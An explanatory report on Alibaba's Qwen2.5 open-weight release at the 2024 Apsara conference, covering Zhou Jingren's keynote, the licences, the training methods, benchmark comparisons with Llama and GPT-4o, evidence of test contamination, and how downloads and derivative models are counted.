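# Zhou Jingren's 2024 Apsara Keynote and the Open Release of Qwen2.5

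## The keynote and the models released

Qwen2.5 is a family of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue it and answer questions. The Chinese company Alibaba released the family on 19 September 2024, putting more than one hundred versions online for anyone to download. Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, the company's cloud-computing arm, announced it that day in a keynote at the Apsara conference in Hangzhou.

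Zhou joined Alibaba in 2015 after working on databases and big data at Microsoft, according to Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, an English translation of his April 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost. He ran search and recommendation for Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and led research at the company's DAMO Academy. By 2024 he also headed Tongyi Lab, which builds Qwen. LatePost called him the main decision-maker on opening Alibaba's models to the public.

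Apsara is Alibaba Cloud's annual showcase. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology, traces it to a 2009 forum for website developers, which took its present name in 2015. Alibaba opened ModelScope, a site for sharing models, in November 2022 and launched Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese) in April 2023. In August 2023, it decided to let people download Qwen models. Qwen2, the generation before Qwen2.5, was three months old when Zhou gave the keynote.

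A model's parameters are the numbers set during its training, and "72B" means 72 billion of them. Developers first train a base model, which only continues text, and then train it further to answer requests. The result is an instruction-tuned model, whose name usually ends in "Instruct". A quantised model is a copy at lower numerical precision, which needs less memory. An open-weight model is one whose parameters other people can download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. A hosted model stays on the company's servers, where customers use it. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model, adds an adapter (a small set of extra parameters), merges it with another model or quantises it has made a derivative model. Most of these files are on ModelScope or its larger American counterpart, Hugging Face. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions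 or tasks.

### What Zhou announced

Zhou opened by claiming that Alibaba Cloud was setting new standards for AI infrastructure, according to *Alibaba Cloud sounds the "AI Infrastructure" charge* (2024), a same-day report by the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn. He then presented new models, new hardware and lower prices.

The models were Qwen2.5 and an upgrade to Qwen-Max, the company's hosted flagship, which Zhou placed close to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In its English press release, Alibaba Cloud (2024) named no rival and called Qwen-Max "on par with other state-of-the-art models". A chart caption in the same release labels the model "Qwen2.5-Max", a name Alibaba used again for a different model in early 2025. Alibaba also claimed that the largest downloadable Qwen2.5 model beat Meta's much bigger Llama 3.1 405B on several important benchmarks, though not all. It said developers had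 already built over 50,000 models on Qwen. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud unveils latest Qwen 2.5 LLM* (2024) cites another figure from the company's Chinese announcement, an overall improvement of more than 18% over the previous generation, with no benchmark given.

The price cuts applied to three hosted models. The largest cut was 85%, and the lowest price fell to 0.3 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). China Daily's *Open-source Qwen 2.5 models able to support autos, gaming and sci-tech* reported the 85% cut for Qwen-Turbo, one of the cheaper hosted models. Other reports from the same day give different numbers because they quote a different speaker, Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. He told the conference that prices had fallen 97% in a year, to as little as 0.50 yuan per million tokens (Chen, 2024, *Alibaba’s Cloud Computing Arm to Keep Slashing AI Model Prices,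 CEO Says*). If 0.3 yuan is Qwen-Turbo's new price, its price before the 85% cut was 2 yuan, so Wu was probably talking about another model.

Some people in China's AI industry thought such price cuts came too early and would stifle the market. KrASIA's *Will AI help Alibaba Cloud find its second wind?* (2024) reports that Zhou denied Alibaba was giving up profit to lower prices. He attributed the cuts to faster model updates and more efficient systems for running the models. He compared AI's situation to the early years of cloud computing, when repeated price cuts brought in customers and the larger scale lowered costs. He thought AI was still too expensive for future uses.

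Zhou argued that the centre of computing is moving from general-purpose processors to GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He showed servers, networking, storage and a platform that schedules work across tens of thousands of chips. Alibaba Cloud's press release also covers a text-to-video model, a programming assistant and a data-centre design that the company said cuts construction time by up to half.

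Alibaba Group's press release, *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Qwen2.5, Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Enhancements at 2024 Apsara Conference* (2024), quotes Zhou in English calling the launch "our most expansive open-source initiative to date". The quotation reads like a prepared statement, though the release presents part of it as something he said at the event. He very likely did say one sentence of it on stage, a promise to keep investing in AI infrastructure so that industries adopt the technology, because Wallstreetcn's account of the speech includes it in slightly different English. Wallstreetcn's English also needs some care, since it puts Wu's estimate of the cost of competing in advanced models at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, ten times the range that Alibaba Group and Chen both give. Its quotations from Zhou are therefore a safer guide to his meaning than to his exact words.

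### Zhou's case for openness

On stage, Zhou said the aim was for companies and developers to "do AI and use AI at the lowest cost". He explained his reasoning more fully in remarks before and after the keynote.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2024, Zhou argued that most AI developers and smaller firms cannot afford to build large models themselves, according to Longport's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren* (2024). A free model removes that barrier. In the press release, he extended the benefit to "developers and corporations of all sizes". In the 2025 interview, he said a free model matters to businesses because they can try it in their own products without hesitating.

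Zhou then turned to the open-source community, which the September statement predicted would grow. By 2025 he was describing a loop in which outside developers contribute technical ideas, companies report what works, and the models improve. Qwen2.5 provides some evidence for this loop. In its launch post, the Qwen team explained that it added the 14B and 32B sizes because users wanted models of roughly 10 to 30 billion parameters for production, and the 3B size because they wanted one for phones. This feedback was about what to build, though. Outsiders with only the weights can make derivatives, but they cannot take part in the original training.

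Zhou expected models to come into wider use as basic inputs to production, much as computing and storage are. He thought openness would spread them faster and speed up the whole industry.

The last step, that wider use of Qwen brings customers to Alibaba's cloud, is mostly other people's inference. Longport's July article said that Alibaba Cloud wanted to drive traffic to its public cloud. Daniel Zhang, Alibaba's chief executive before Wu, had made a similar point in August 2023. TMTPost's *Alibaba Cloud Vows to Bet on AI Revolution* reported his view that the best way to earn money from AI was to have every AI company and every model running on Alibaba's infrastructure. Zhou has also tied models to the cloud. He told LatePost that a weak model makes the cloud's AI services worth less, and he has called open models consistent with the cloud unit's purpose. But when LatePost asked him whether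 openness was a competitive strategy, he talked about adoption and innovation, not sales.

The inference is plausible but hard to test. Zhou reported in July 2024 that Qwen downloads had doubled in two months while business customers of Bailian, Alibaba's platform for hosted models, rose from 90,000 to 230,000. Alibaba had also sharply cut its prices for hosted models that May, and Zhou credited the cuts with bringing in many of those customers. Companies can also run the free weights on their own machines or on clouds that compete with Alibaba's.

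LatePost challenged Zhou with a remark by Harry Shum, a former Microsoft colleague, that whoever is in first place stays closed and whoever is second opens up. Zhou replied that open-source data systems such as Spark and Flink had become the standard in their field. He also argued that staying closed is riskier, because open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often overtakes it. Alibaba only partly followed this reasoning in September 2024, when it released Qwen2.5 openly but kept its flagship, Qwen-Max, on its own servers.

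### What "over one hundred" counts

The hundred-odd models are versions of a much smaller number of trained systems. The press release does not list them all, but the launch documents allow a partial count. The Qwen2.5 language models come in seven sizes, each with a base and an instruction-tuned version. *【国产开源 AI 大模型】Qwen2.5*, a Chinese repost of the team's launch blog, gives the sizes of the specialised models and lists a 32B coding model as still to come.

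| Family | Sizes at launch | Base and instruction-tuned versions | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (general language) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 14 | Apache 2.0, except 3B (Qwen Research) and 72B (Qwen) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.5B, 7B | 4 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5B, 7B, 72B | 6 | Apache 2.0, except 72B (Qwen) |

That makes 24 models before quantisation. The other 76 or more must be mostly quantised copies, which Alibaba made at several levels of precision and by several methods, counting each as a model. Twelve of the 24 are instruction-tuned, and quantised copies of those twelve could make up the whole remainder only if there were more than six of each on average. The total may well therefore include some vision and audio models, which the press release lists among the types covered.

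The announcement is misleading about those vision and audio models. The press release's headline promises 100 "Qwen 2.5 Multimodal Models", meaning models that can handle images, sound or video as well as text, and both TechNode and China Daily repeated the word "multimodal". But the Qwen2.5 models released that day work only with text. The vision model was Qwen2-VL, named for the previous generation, and Alibaba Cloud openly released its 72B version alongside the new family. The audio models also belonged to the Qwen2 generation. *Alibaba’s Answer to DeepSeek*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported the later release of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision family under the newer name. The launch blog is clearer than the headline, listing the combination of text, images and sound in a single model as work still to do.

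The same blog called the launch possibly "the largest opensource release in history", though Alibaba had released more models at once in November 2022, when it put nearly 400 DAMO Academy models on ModelScope, according to Pandaily. Qwen2.5 is more notable for its range of model sizes. The smallest model has about 490 million parameters and suits devices with little memory, while the largest has 72.7 billion and needs powerful hardware. The models from 7B upwards can take in up to 128,000 tokens at a time, and the smaller ones up to 32,000.

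### Licences, and why "open-weight" is the better word

Most of the Qwen2.5 models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. One of the exceptions is the model about which Alibaba made its boldest claims.

The 3B language model has a research licence, so companies need separate permission to use it commercially. The 72B model has Alibaba's own Qwen licence, which allows commercial use, but a company whose product has more than 100 million monthly active users must ask Alibaba for a licence, according to the text at ScanCode LicenseDB, an archive of software licences. *More, Better Open Source Options*, another article in The Batch, described both models as needing special arrangements for commercial use, but the 72B needs them only above that threshold. Very few companies have products that big, but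 they include Alibaba's main competitors.

Another clause applies even to people who may never run the 72B model themselves. Anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train another model, and then distributes that model, must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation. The Hugging Face user misdelivery quoted the clause in *Question* while asking what it allowed. Qwen (2024) put the 72B mathematics model under the same licence.

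Alibaba's press release calls all of this "open-source". The term is contested for AI, as *Open-Source AI* (2025), a research report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, acknowledges. In ordinary software it means that people get the source code and may use it for any purpose. Research-only licences and caps on users fail the second condition. Even the Apache-licensed models come without their training text. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (An Yang, Baosong Yang, Beichen Zhang and colleagues, 2024), published in December 2024, describes that text only in outline and mentions a proprietary model for filtering it and a proprietary set of training questions. Someone with the weights can run and modify Qwen2.5 but cannot rebuild it. "Open-weight" is the exact term for this, and the technical report, which Zhou co-wrote, also uses it.

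Three models in the launch documents, Qwen-Max, Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo, had no downloadable weights. The December report covers Plus and Turbo, both mixture-of-experts models, which save computation by using only part of the network for each token. It evaluates a November version of Turbo and a version of Plus that had not yet been released, so its scores do not apply to the hosted models available to customers on the day of the keynote.

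### How Alibaba trained the models

The Qwen team trained the base models on up to 18 trillion tokens of text, up from 7 trillion for Qwen2. It used Qwen2 models to score and filter the text and to generate some of it, and it cut back on shopping, social-media and entertainment pages in favour of science and technology. It also removed text that closely matched benchmark questions, because having test questions in the training data (contamination) can inflate a model's scores. The team then fine-tuned the models on over one million example answers and applied two stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from judgements of its own answers. The first stage used about 150,000 pairs of answers, each with one that had passed a quality check and one that had failed, and trained the model to favour the one that passed (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). In the second stage,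 the model generated eight answers to each question and a separate reward model scored them. Training then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it (group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO).

### What the documents contain on safety

Alibaba's press release and the team's launch posts contain nothing on safety testing. The technical report contains a little on the subject. Harmlessness is one of six criteria used to rate the answers that trained the reward model, along with truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance and freedom from bias. An answer is considered harmless if it avoids content that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behaviour.

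The only safety scores in the results of the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* are for that reward model. It scored 92.71 on the safety part of Reward Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The three rival reward models scored between 91.50 and 95.10. The model that graded Qwen2.5's answers could therefore usually distinguish a safe answer from an unsafe one, about as well as its peers could. These scores don't show whether Qwen2.5 itself gives safe answers, and the report found that a reward model's benchmark score did not reliably predict how good the resulting language model would be.

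There is no figure for how often the released models refuse dangerous requests, how easily a user can talk them out of refusing, or whether they could help with something like a cyberattack. The tests under "Alignment Tasks" in the results tables instead measure how well a model follows instructions and how much judges like its replies. The nearest thing to a safety result is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The 72B base model scored 60.4 on it, up from 54.8 for its predecessor.

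The gap matters more for open weights than for a hosted service. Alibaba can filter Qwen-Max's inputs and outputs and update the model if something goes wrong, but it has no such control over downloaded copies. Half of the 24 unquantised models were base models, which had not gone through the harmlessness training.

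## Benchmark results against Llama and closed models

Accounts of the launch differ on how decisively Qwen2.5 beat Llama. Gelonghui Finance's *The heavy-duty open source Qwen2.5 from Tongyi surpasses Llama in performance* (2024), a machine-translated report of the keynote, says the 72B model outperformed Llama 3.1 405B outright. The Qwen team's blog claimed a win only "in several critical tasks", and its December technical report called the model "competitive" with Llama. The team's results fit the more cautious wording.

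Even matching Llama 3.1 405B would have been a good result for Qwen2.5-72B, because Llama is more than five times the size. Both models use all their parameters for every token, so Llama needs over five times as much computation to generate the same text. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Qwen's weights take up about 145 gigabytes and just fit on two of the 80-gigabyte GPUs common in 2024. Llama's take up about 810 gigabytes, too much for a server with eight of those GPUs unless the weights are quantised.

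### Qwen2.5-72B against Llama 3.1 405B

The Qwen team compared the instruction-tuned versions on 14 benchmarks. Scores are percentages, except on the last two, where a judge gives marks out of ten.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| MMLU-redux | Exam questions from an older test, with errors corrected | 86.8 | 86.2 |
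| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 49.0 | 51.1 |
| MATH | School competition mathematics | 83.1 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K | Primary-school word problems | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 86.6 | 89.0 |
| MBPP | Basic Python tasks | 88.2 | 84.5 |
| MultiPL-E | Similar tasks in other programming languages | 75.1 | 73.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, May 2023 to September 2024 | 55.5 | 41.6 |
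| LiveBench | Mixed questions that its makers regularly replace | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check, such as length limits | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult user requests, with another model as judge | 81.2 | 69.3 |
| AlignBench | Requests in Chinese, with another model as judge | 8.16 | 5.95 |
| MT-Bench | Two-turn conversations, with another model as judge | 9.35 | 9.08 |

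Qwen2.5 scores higher than Llama 3.1 on eight benchmarks and lower on six. All six losses are by less than 2.5 points, and the gap on HumanEval is four problems out of 164. Qwen's largest leads are on MATH, LiveCodeBench, Arena-Hard and AlignBench. The AlignBench comparison favours Qwen because the test is in Chinese, which is not among the eight languages that Meta lists Llama 3.1 as supporting. Arena-Hard is designed to predict which of two answers people would vote for, but a language model does the judging, and such judges tend to favour long answers.

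*More, Better Open Source Options* gives a slightly lower count, seven of 14, because it counts only benchmarks where Qwen also beat Mistral Large 2. That model, from the French company Mistral, has 123 billion parameters and came first on MultiPL-E.

The evidence on the base models is more limited. In the team's table, 14 of the 22 rows have no score for Llama 405B, probably because the team copied Meta's published figures instead of running the model. Qwen scores higher on five of the other eight. Its leads are large on MATH (62.1 to 53.8) and MBPP (84.7 to 73.0), and small on GSM8K, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the reasoning test BBH. It scores lower on MMLU-Pro (58.1 to 61.6), HumanEval (59.1 to 61.0) and Winogrande (83.9 to 86.7), which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The blog's description of the two base models as "comparable" is fair.

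The smaller Qwen2.5 models' results are a reason not to treat these tables as a ranking of general ability. The 32B model also beats Llama 405B on six of the 14 benchmarks. The 7B model, with less than a fiftieth of Llama's parameters, scores 75.5 on MATH to Llama's 73.8, but trails it by 17 points on MMLU-Pro. Alibaba may have trained its models heavily on this kind of mathematics, or the training data may have included some of the test problems.

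### The hosted models against GPT-4o and Claude

Alibaba compared its hosted models, Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus, with closed rivals. TMTPost's *Alibaba Upgrades Flagship Model to Qwen-Max, Approaching GPT-4o Performance* (2024) reported that Qwen-Max was comparable to GPT-4o on six benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, MATH, GSM8K, MBPP, MultiPL-E and LiveCodeBench) and ahead of it in mathematics and coding. The article also reported that the model's "alignment with human preferences" had grown by over 700% since April 2023, which is hard to interpret without a scale.

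The Qwen team was more modest about Qwen-Plus. In its launch post on Alibaba Cloud's site, the team put the model well ahead of DeepSeek-V2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and roughly level with Llama 405B, but conceded that it trailed GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet "in some aspects". According to *More, Better Open Source Options*, Qwen-Plus beat both on MATH, LiveCodeBench and Arena-Hard. Among the percentage-scored tests, the 72B model also had its widest leads over Llama on these three.

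### Tests by outsiders

OpenCompass, an evaluation project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, regularly ranks models on language, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, following instructions and acting as agents. In September 2024, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct became the first open model to top the ranking, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen 2.5 tops OpenCompass LLM Leaderboard in its September update*. It scored 74.2 in coding and 77 in mathematics, where the post appears to put Claude 3.5 at 72.1 and GPT-4o at 70.6.

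OpenCompass also keeps a leaderboard of results on public benchmarks and was still adding models to it in April 2025. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 MATH problems, AIME is a much harder American school math competition, and GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | Qwen-Max, September 2024 | GPT-4o, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.99 | 84.84 | 81.70 | 83.92 |
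| BBH | 82.47 | 85.62 | 86.32 | 87.47 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.02 | 54.55 | 46.46 | 56.57 |
| MATH-500 | 84.80 | 74.00 | 83.00 | 79.20 |
| AIME | 23.33 | 30.00 | 23.33 | 16.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.31 | 73.78 | 70.25 | 74.43 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.25 | 44.75 | 57.25 | 46.75 |
| HumanEval | 84.15 | 87.20 | 90.85 | 91.46 |
| Simple mean | 67.29 | 66.84 | 67.40 | 67.06 |

In OpenCompass's tests, the 72B Qwen2.5 model beats Llama on only two of eight benchmarks, but its mean score is slightly higher because it wins those two by more than ten points each. OpenCompass ran a quantised copy of Llama, which may have lowered Llama's scores slightly.

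The scores support the claim that Qwen-Max was close to GPT-4o. The two models' means are almost identical, and Qwen-Max is ahead on both mathematics tests and LiveCodeBench, though ten points behind on graduate-level science. More surprisingly, these tests suggest that Qwen-Max, the flagship Alibaba kept on its own servers, was hardly better than the 72B model it released openly. Qwen-Max scores higher on two of the eight tests, ties on two and scores lower on four.

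Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says its capability index combined over 42 benchmarks in late 2025. Its page *Qwen2.5-72B* ranks the model sixth of the 75 tracked at its release, with a score of 127, the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The two models also tie on GPQA Diamond at 49%, but Qwen leads 63% to 53% on the hardest level of MATH.

By 4 December 2026, Qwen2.5-72B had fallen to joint 173rd of 248 models, and the best model's score was 173. Epoch AI also lists the model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Qwen2.5-72B's was about five minutes, and the best model's is now over 17 hours.

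### Had the models seen the questions?

Mathematics accounts for a good part of Qwen2.5's advantage in all these comparisons, so contamination matters most there. The Qwen team's filter, according to the technical report, compared each training text *t* with each test question *q* by finding their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It deleted the training text if

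LCS(*t*, *q*) ≥ 13 tokens and LCS(*t*, *q*) ≥ 0.6 × the length of the shorter text.

For example, the rule removes a long web page that contains 30 of the tokens in a 50-token question, in the same order. The rule should catch an exact copy but can miss a translation or a thorough rewording.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether problems had got through anyway. They gave each model the first part of a mathematics problem and let it continue, then checked whether it reproduced the rest of the problem exactly. These are the percentages of problems that each base model completed word for word from the first 60%:

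| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.60 | 21.20 | 3.80 |
| AMC (school competition) | 42.17 | 33.73 | 0.00 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.00 | 13.33 | 0.00 |
| MinervaMath (university level) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

This is very hard to explain without contamination. Mathematical skill alone would not enable a model to reproduce the exact wording of the end of a question, and the ability disappears on problems published after Qwen2.5's release. Wu and colleagues suspect that the contamination came from GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems alongside their solutions. The leak was uneven, since the models could complete almost none of the questions in MinervaMath, which also predates Qwen2.5.

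A second test in the same paper is less convincing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the question, against 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. But that Llama model is a base model, and it correctly answered only 1.6% of the complete questions in the same set-up. In a fairer comparison, between instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 31.2% of the truncated questions and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 15.0%, so a model can evidently get some of them right without having memorised them.

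Wu and colleagues tested only the 7B version of Qwen2.5, so they did not measure how much the 72B model had memorized. Their results for Qwen3, the next generation, suggest that the larger model would have memorized no less. The share of MATH-500 problems that the Qwen3 base models completed rose with size, from 21.8% at 4B to 32.0% at 8B and 43.6% at 14B.

### The random-reward experiments

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li, Rui Xin and colleagues, raised similar doubts. It used a form of reinforcement learning in which a program rewards the model for each correct final answer. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on this kind of training. Llama and OLMo 2, an American model with public training data, improved little or got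 worse. Qwen's gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect and traced part of it to the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 when given the plain question, but only 50.6% when the question came in the official chat format, which a base model has never learned to use. Much of the apparent gain from training came from the model learning that format.

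They attributed the rest to memory, reinforced by a quirk of the training method, GRPO. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved more than a set proportion, here 20%, from its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops it from rising. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes roughly cancel out. Random rewards therefore strengthen outputs that were already likely, which on MATH-500 include memorised answers.

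To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, combining whole numbers up to 100 with fractions, squares and cubes in chains of up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and held back 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. Since exact answers were rare, they gave partial credit for an answer *a* close to the right answer *b*:

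reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + ε), 1),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

They concluded that the earlier gains came from contamination rather than mathematical strength. This somewhat overstates what the experiment showed, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than its novelty, and the partial-credit reward was also different.

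Other researchers have proposed different explanations. Shao and colleagues thought random rewards strengthened Qwen's habit of reasoning in code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random and other uninformative rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, although Llama almost never writes code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of OLMo 2 with random rewards and argued that such training can bring out whatever useful behaviour a model is already capable of. If so, contamination isn't necessary for the effect. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

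None of this makes MATH-500 a reliable test of Qwen2.5. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends its random-reward experiments against the charge of contamination on the grounds that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen's. It accepts that test sets such as MATH-500 may be contaminated, and notes that the Qwen2.5-Math report acknowledges the possibility. The dispute is about why random rewards work, but the launch scores depend on whether Qwen had seen the test problems.

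### Which launch claims this weakens

The claim most affected is the 72B model's lead in mathematics, which the Qwen team listed first among its strengths. Without MATH, the model beats Llama 405B on seven of 13 benchmarks instead of eight of 14. Without MATH-500, it goes from leading Llama in mean score on the OpenCompass leaderboard to trailing it, 64.8 to 65.8. Either change leaves enough support to call Qwen competitive with Llama, but not to say that it outperforms Llama.

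The mathematics results still deserve some credence. On LiveMathBench's problems from May 2025, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 10.06% over 16 attempts and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 3.25%. Wu and colleagues themselves judged Qwen2.5 stronger than Llama at mathematics. The same may be true of the larger models, but the AIME results on the OpenCompass leaderboard don't show this. Llama 405B solved nine of the 30 problems and Qwen2.5-72B solved seven.

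The memorisation studies did not test the coding and conversation benchmarks, so those leads stand for now. Arena-Hard has no answer key to memorise, and LiveCodeBench reduces the risk of memorisation by collecting newly published problems. However, the Qwen team used LiveCodeBench problems from as early as 16 months before the release, so some of the earlier ones could have been in the training data.

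## Counts of downloads and derivative models

Alibaba Cloud's launch press release reported more than 40 million downloads of Qwen models since April 2023 across Hugging Face, ModelScope and similar sites. It also reported over 50,000 models built on Qwen, counting only those on Hugging Face. Some launch-day coverage added that Qwen ranked second in the world, behind Llama, but the English press release does not include this ranking.

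The 40 million downloads counted up to mid-September were of earlier Qwen models, since Alibaba didn't release Qwen2.5 until September 19. Gelonghui Finance, which carried the ranking, wrongly credited them to Qwen2.5.

### Whether Qwen was second only to Llama

Three weeks before the keynote, Meta's *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine of AI* (2024) reported almost 350 million Llama downloads on Hugging Face alone and more than 60,000 derivative models. Llama therefore had nearly nine times Qwen's downloads but only about a fifth more derivatives.

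Qwen's claim to second place is harder to check, because Mistral had been popular for longer. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. From November 2023 to March 2025, six months after the keynote, it counted 97 million downloads of Chinese models and 65 million of European models, which were mostly Mistral's. The Chinese total includes DeepSeek's models, and Qwen's downloads were growing quickly, so Mistral could still have been ahead of Qwen in September 2024.

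The figure of 50,000 derivatives may also include spam. Lambert and Brand found a spike in new Qwen derivatives in June 2024 and attributed most of it to spam. Alibaba announced its total three months later and did not say whether it had excluded spam models.

### How Hugging Face counts

A model usually consists of several files. To avoid counting one download several times, Hugging Face counts requests for particular files only, according to its *Models Download Stats*. A reply in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* explains that these include a small settings file by default, and that a request for information about the file counts too, even if the server doesn't send the file.

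Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes the totals as "not deduplicated by user". An automated software test that loads a model every night can add 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one.

Counts of derivative models on Hugging Face rely on a field called "base_model", where uploaders can name a model's parent. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four possible relations to the parent: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised copy. The site infers the relation unless the uploader sets it. Many uploaders leave "base_model" blank. An undated count in librarian-bots' *Base model explorer* found a named parent for only 38% of about 889,000 models. Some of the others were original models with no parent to name, but a count based on this field would miss any derivatives among them.

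One training run can result in several repositories (pages with their own files). In a hypothetical case, a developer fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on legal documents, then uploads the adapter and a full model with the adapter built in to separate repositories. If other users make five quantised copies of the full model for different hardware and software, and put each in its own repository as Hugging Face suggests, there are seven repositories in total.

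The number of derivatives that Qwen gets from this depends on the counting rule:

- A count of every descendant gives seven.
- A count of models that name Qwen2.5 as their direct parent gives two, because the quantised copies name the legal model.
- Lambert and Brand's method gives at most two. They require a parent on their list of leading models and more than five downloads, and they leave out copies in formats meant for running models on personal computers.
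- If the developer leaves the field blank on both uploads, a count based on that field gives zero.

### What the counts show about adoption

Most uploaded models get very little use. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that about half the models on its site had fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. In August it reported that the share with fewer than 200 was 85.6%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Five months of new uploads can't explain such a large difference, so the method probably changed. If the August share applied to Qwen's derivatives in 2024, only about 7,000 of the 50,000 would have reached 200 downloads.

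Downloads are also heavily weighted towards small models. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of the downloads they tracked. These are their totals for some of the models in May 2026:

| Model | Downloads |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 175 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 152.4 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 133.8 million |
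| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 21.6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (base) | 20.6 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7 million |

The model Alibaba promoted most at the launch had few downloads compared with others in the Qwen2.5 family. Llama 3.1 405B had three times as many, despite needing far more hardware. Qwen2.5 is popular mainly because of its small models, which need little computing power and are often loaded by automated tests.

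Researchers also get quite different totals. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, counted more than 750 million downloads of small Qwen2.5 models in 2025 alone, against more than 500 million for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. In Lambert and Brand's lists, the eight most popular small Qwen2.5 models had only about 620 million downloads over their lifetimes. Part of the difference may come from less popular versions, which the total for those eight models excludes, and part from Lambert and Brand's removal of suspicious download spikes.

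Larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 rank much higher when unique downloaders are counted instead of downloads. Praas and colleagues point to a table showing this in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models on Hugging Face.

Trends are more reliable than totals, provided the method stays the same. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, just before the keynote, and then fell to 11%. Lambert and Brand call the release of Qwen2.5 pivotal to that change. Its effect is hard to separate from that of later releases, particularly Qwen3 in April 2025, but the timing supports their view.

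Qwen's lead in derivatives does not extend to every kind of use. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, publishes how much text each one handles. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the open-model traffic there and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%. These figures cover only the ten busiest open models each month, which puts Qwen at a disadvantage because its users are spread over dozens of models. They also leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machine.

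### Alibaba's totals from 2024 to 2026

The earliest figure in the series comes from a company summit in May 2024. Alizila's *Alibaba Cloud’s Qwen LLM Tops 90,000 Enterprise Clients in First Year* reported over 7 million downloads on sites including Hugging Face and GitHub. The article also announces a "Qwen 2.5", an earlier use of the name unrelated to the open family released in September.

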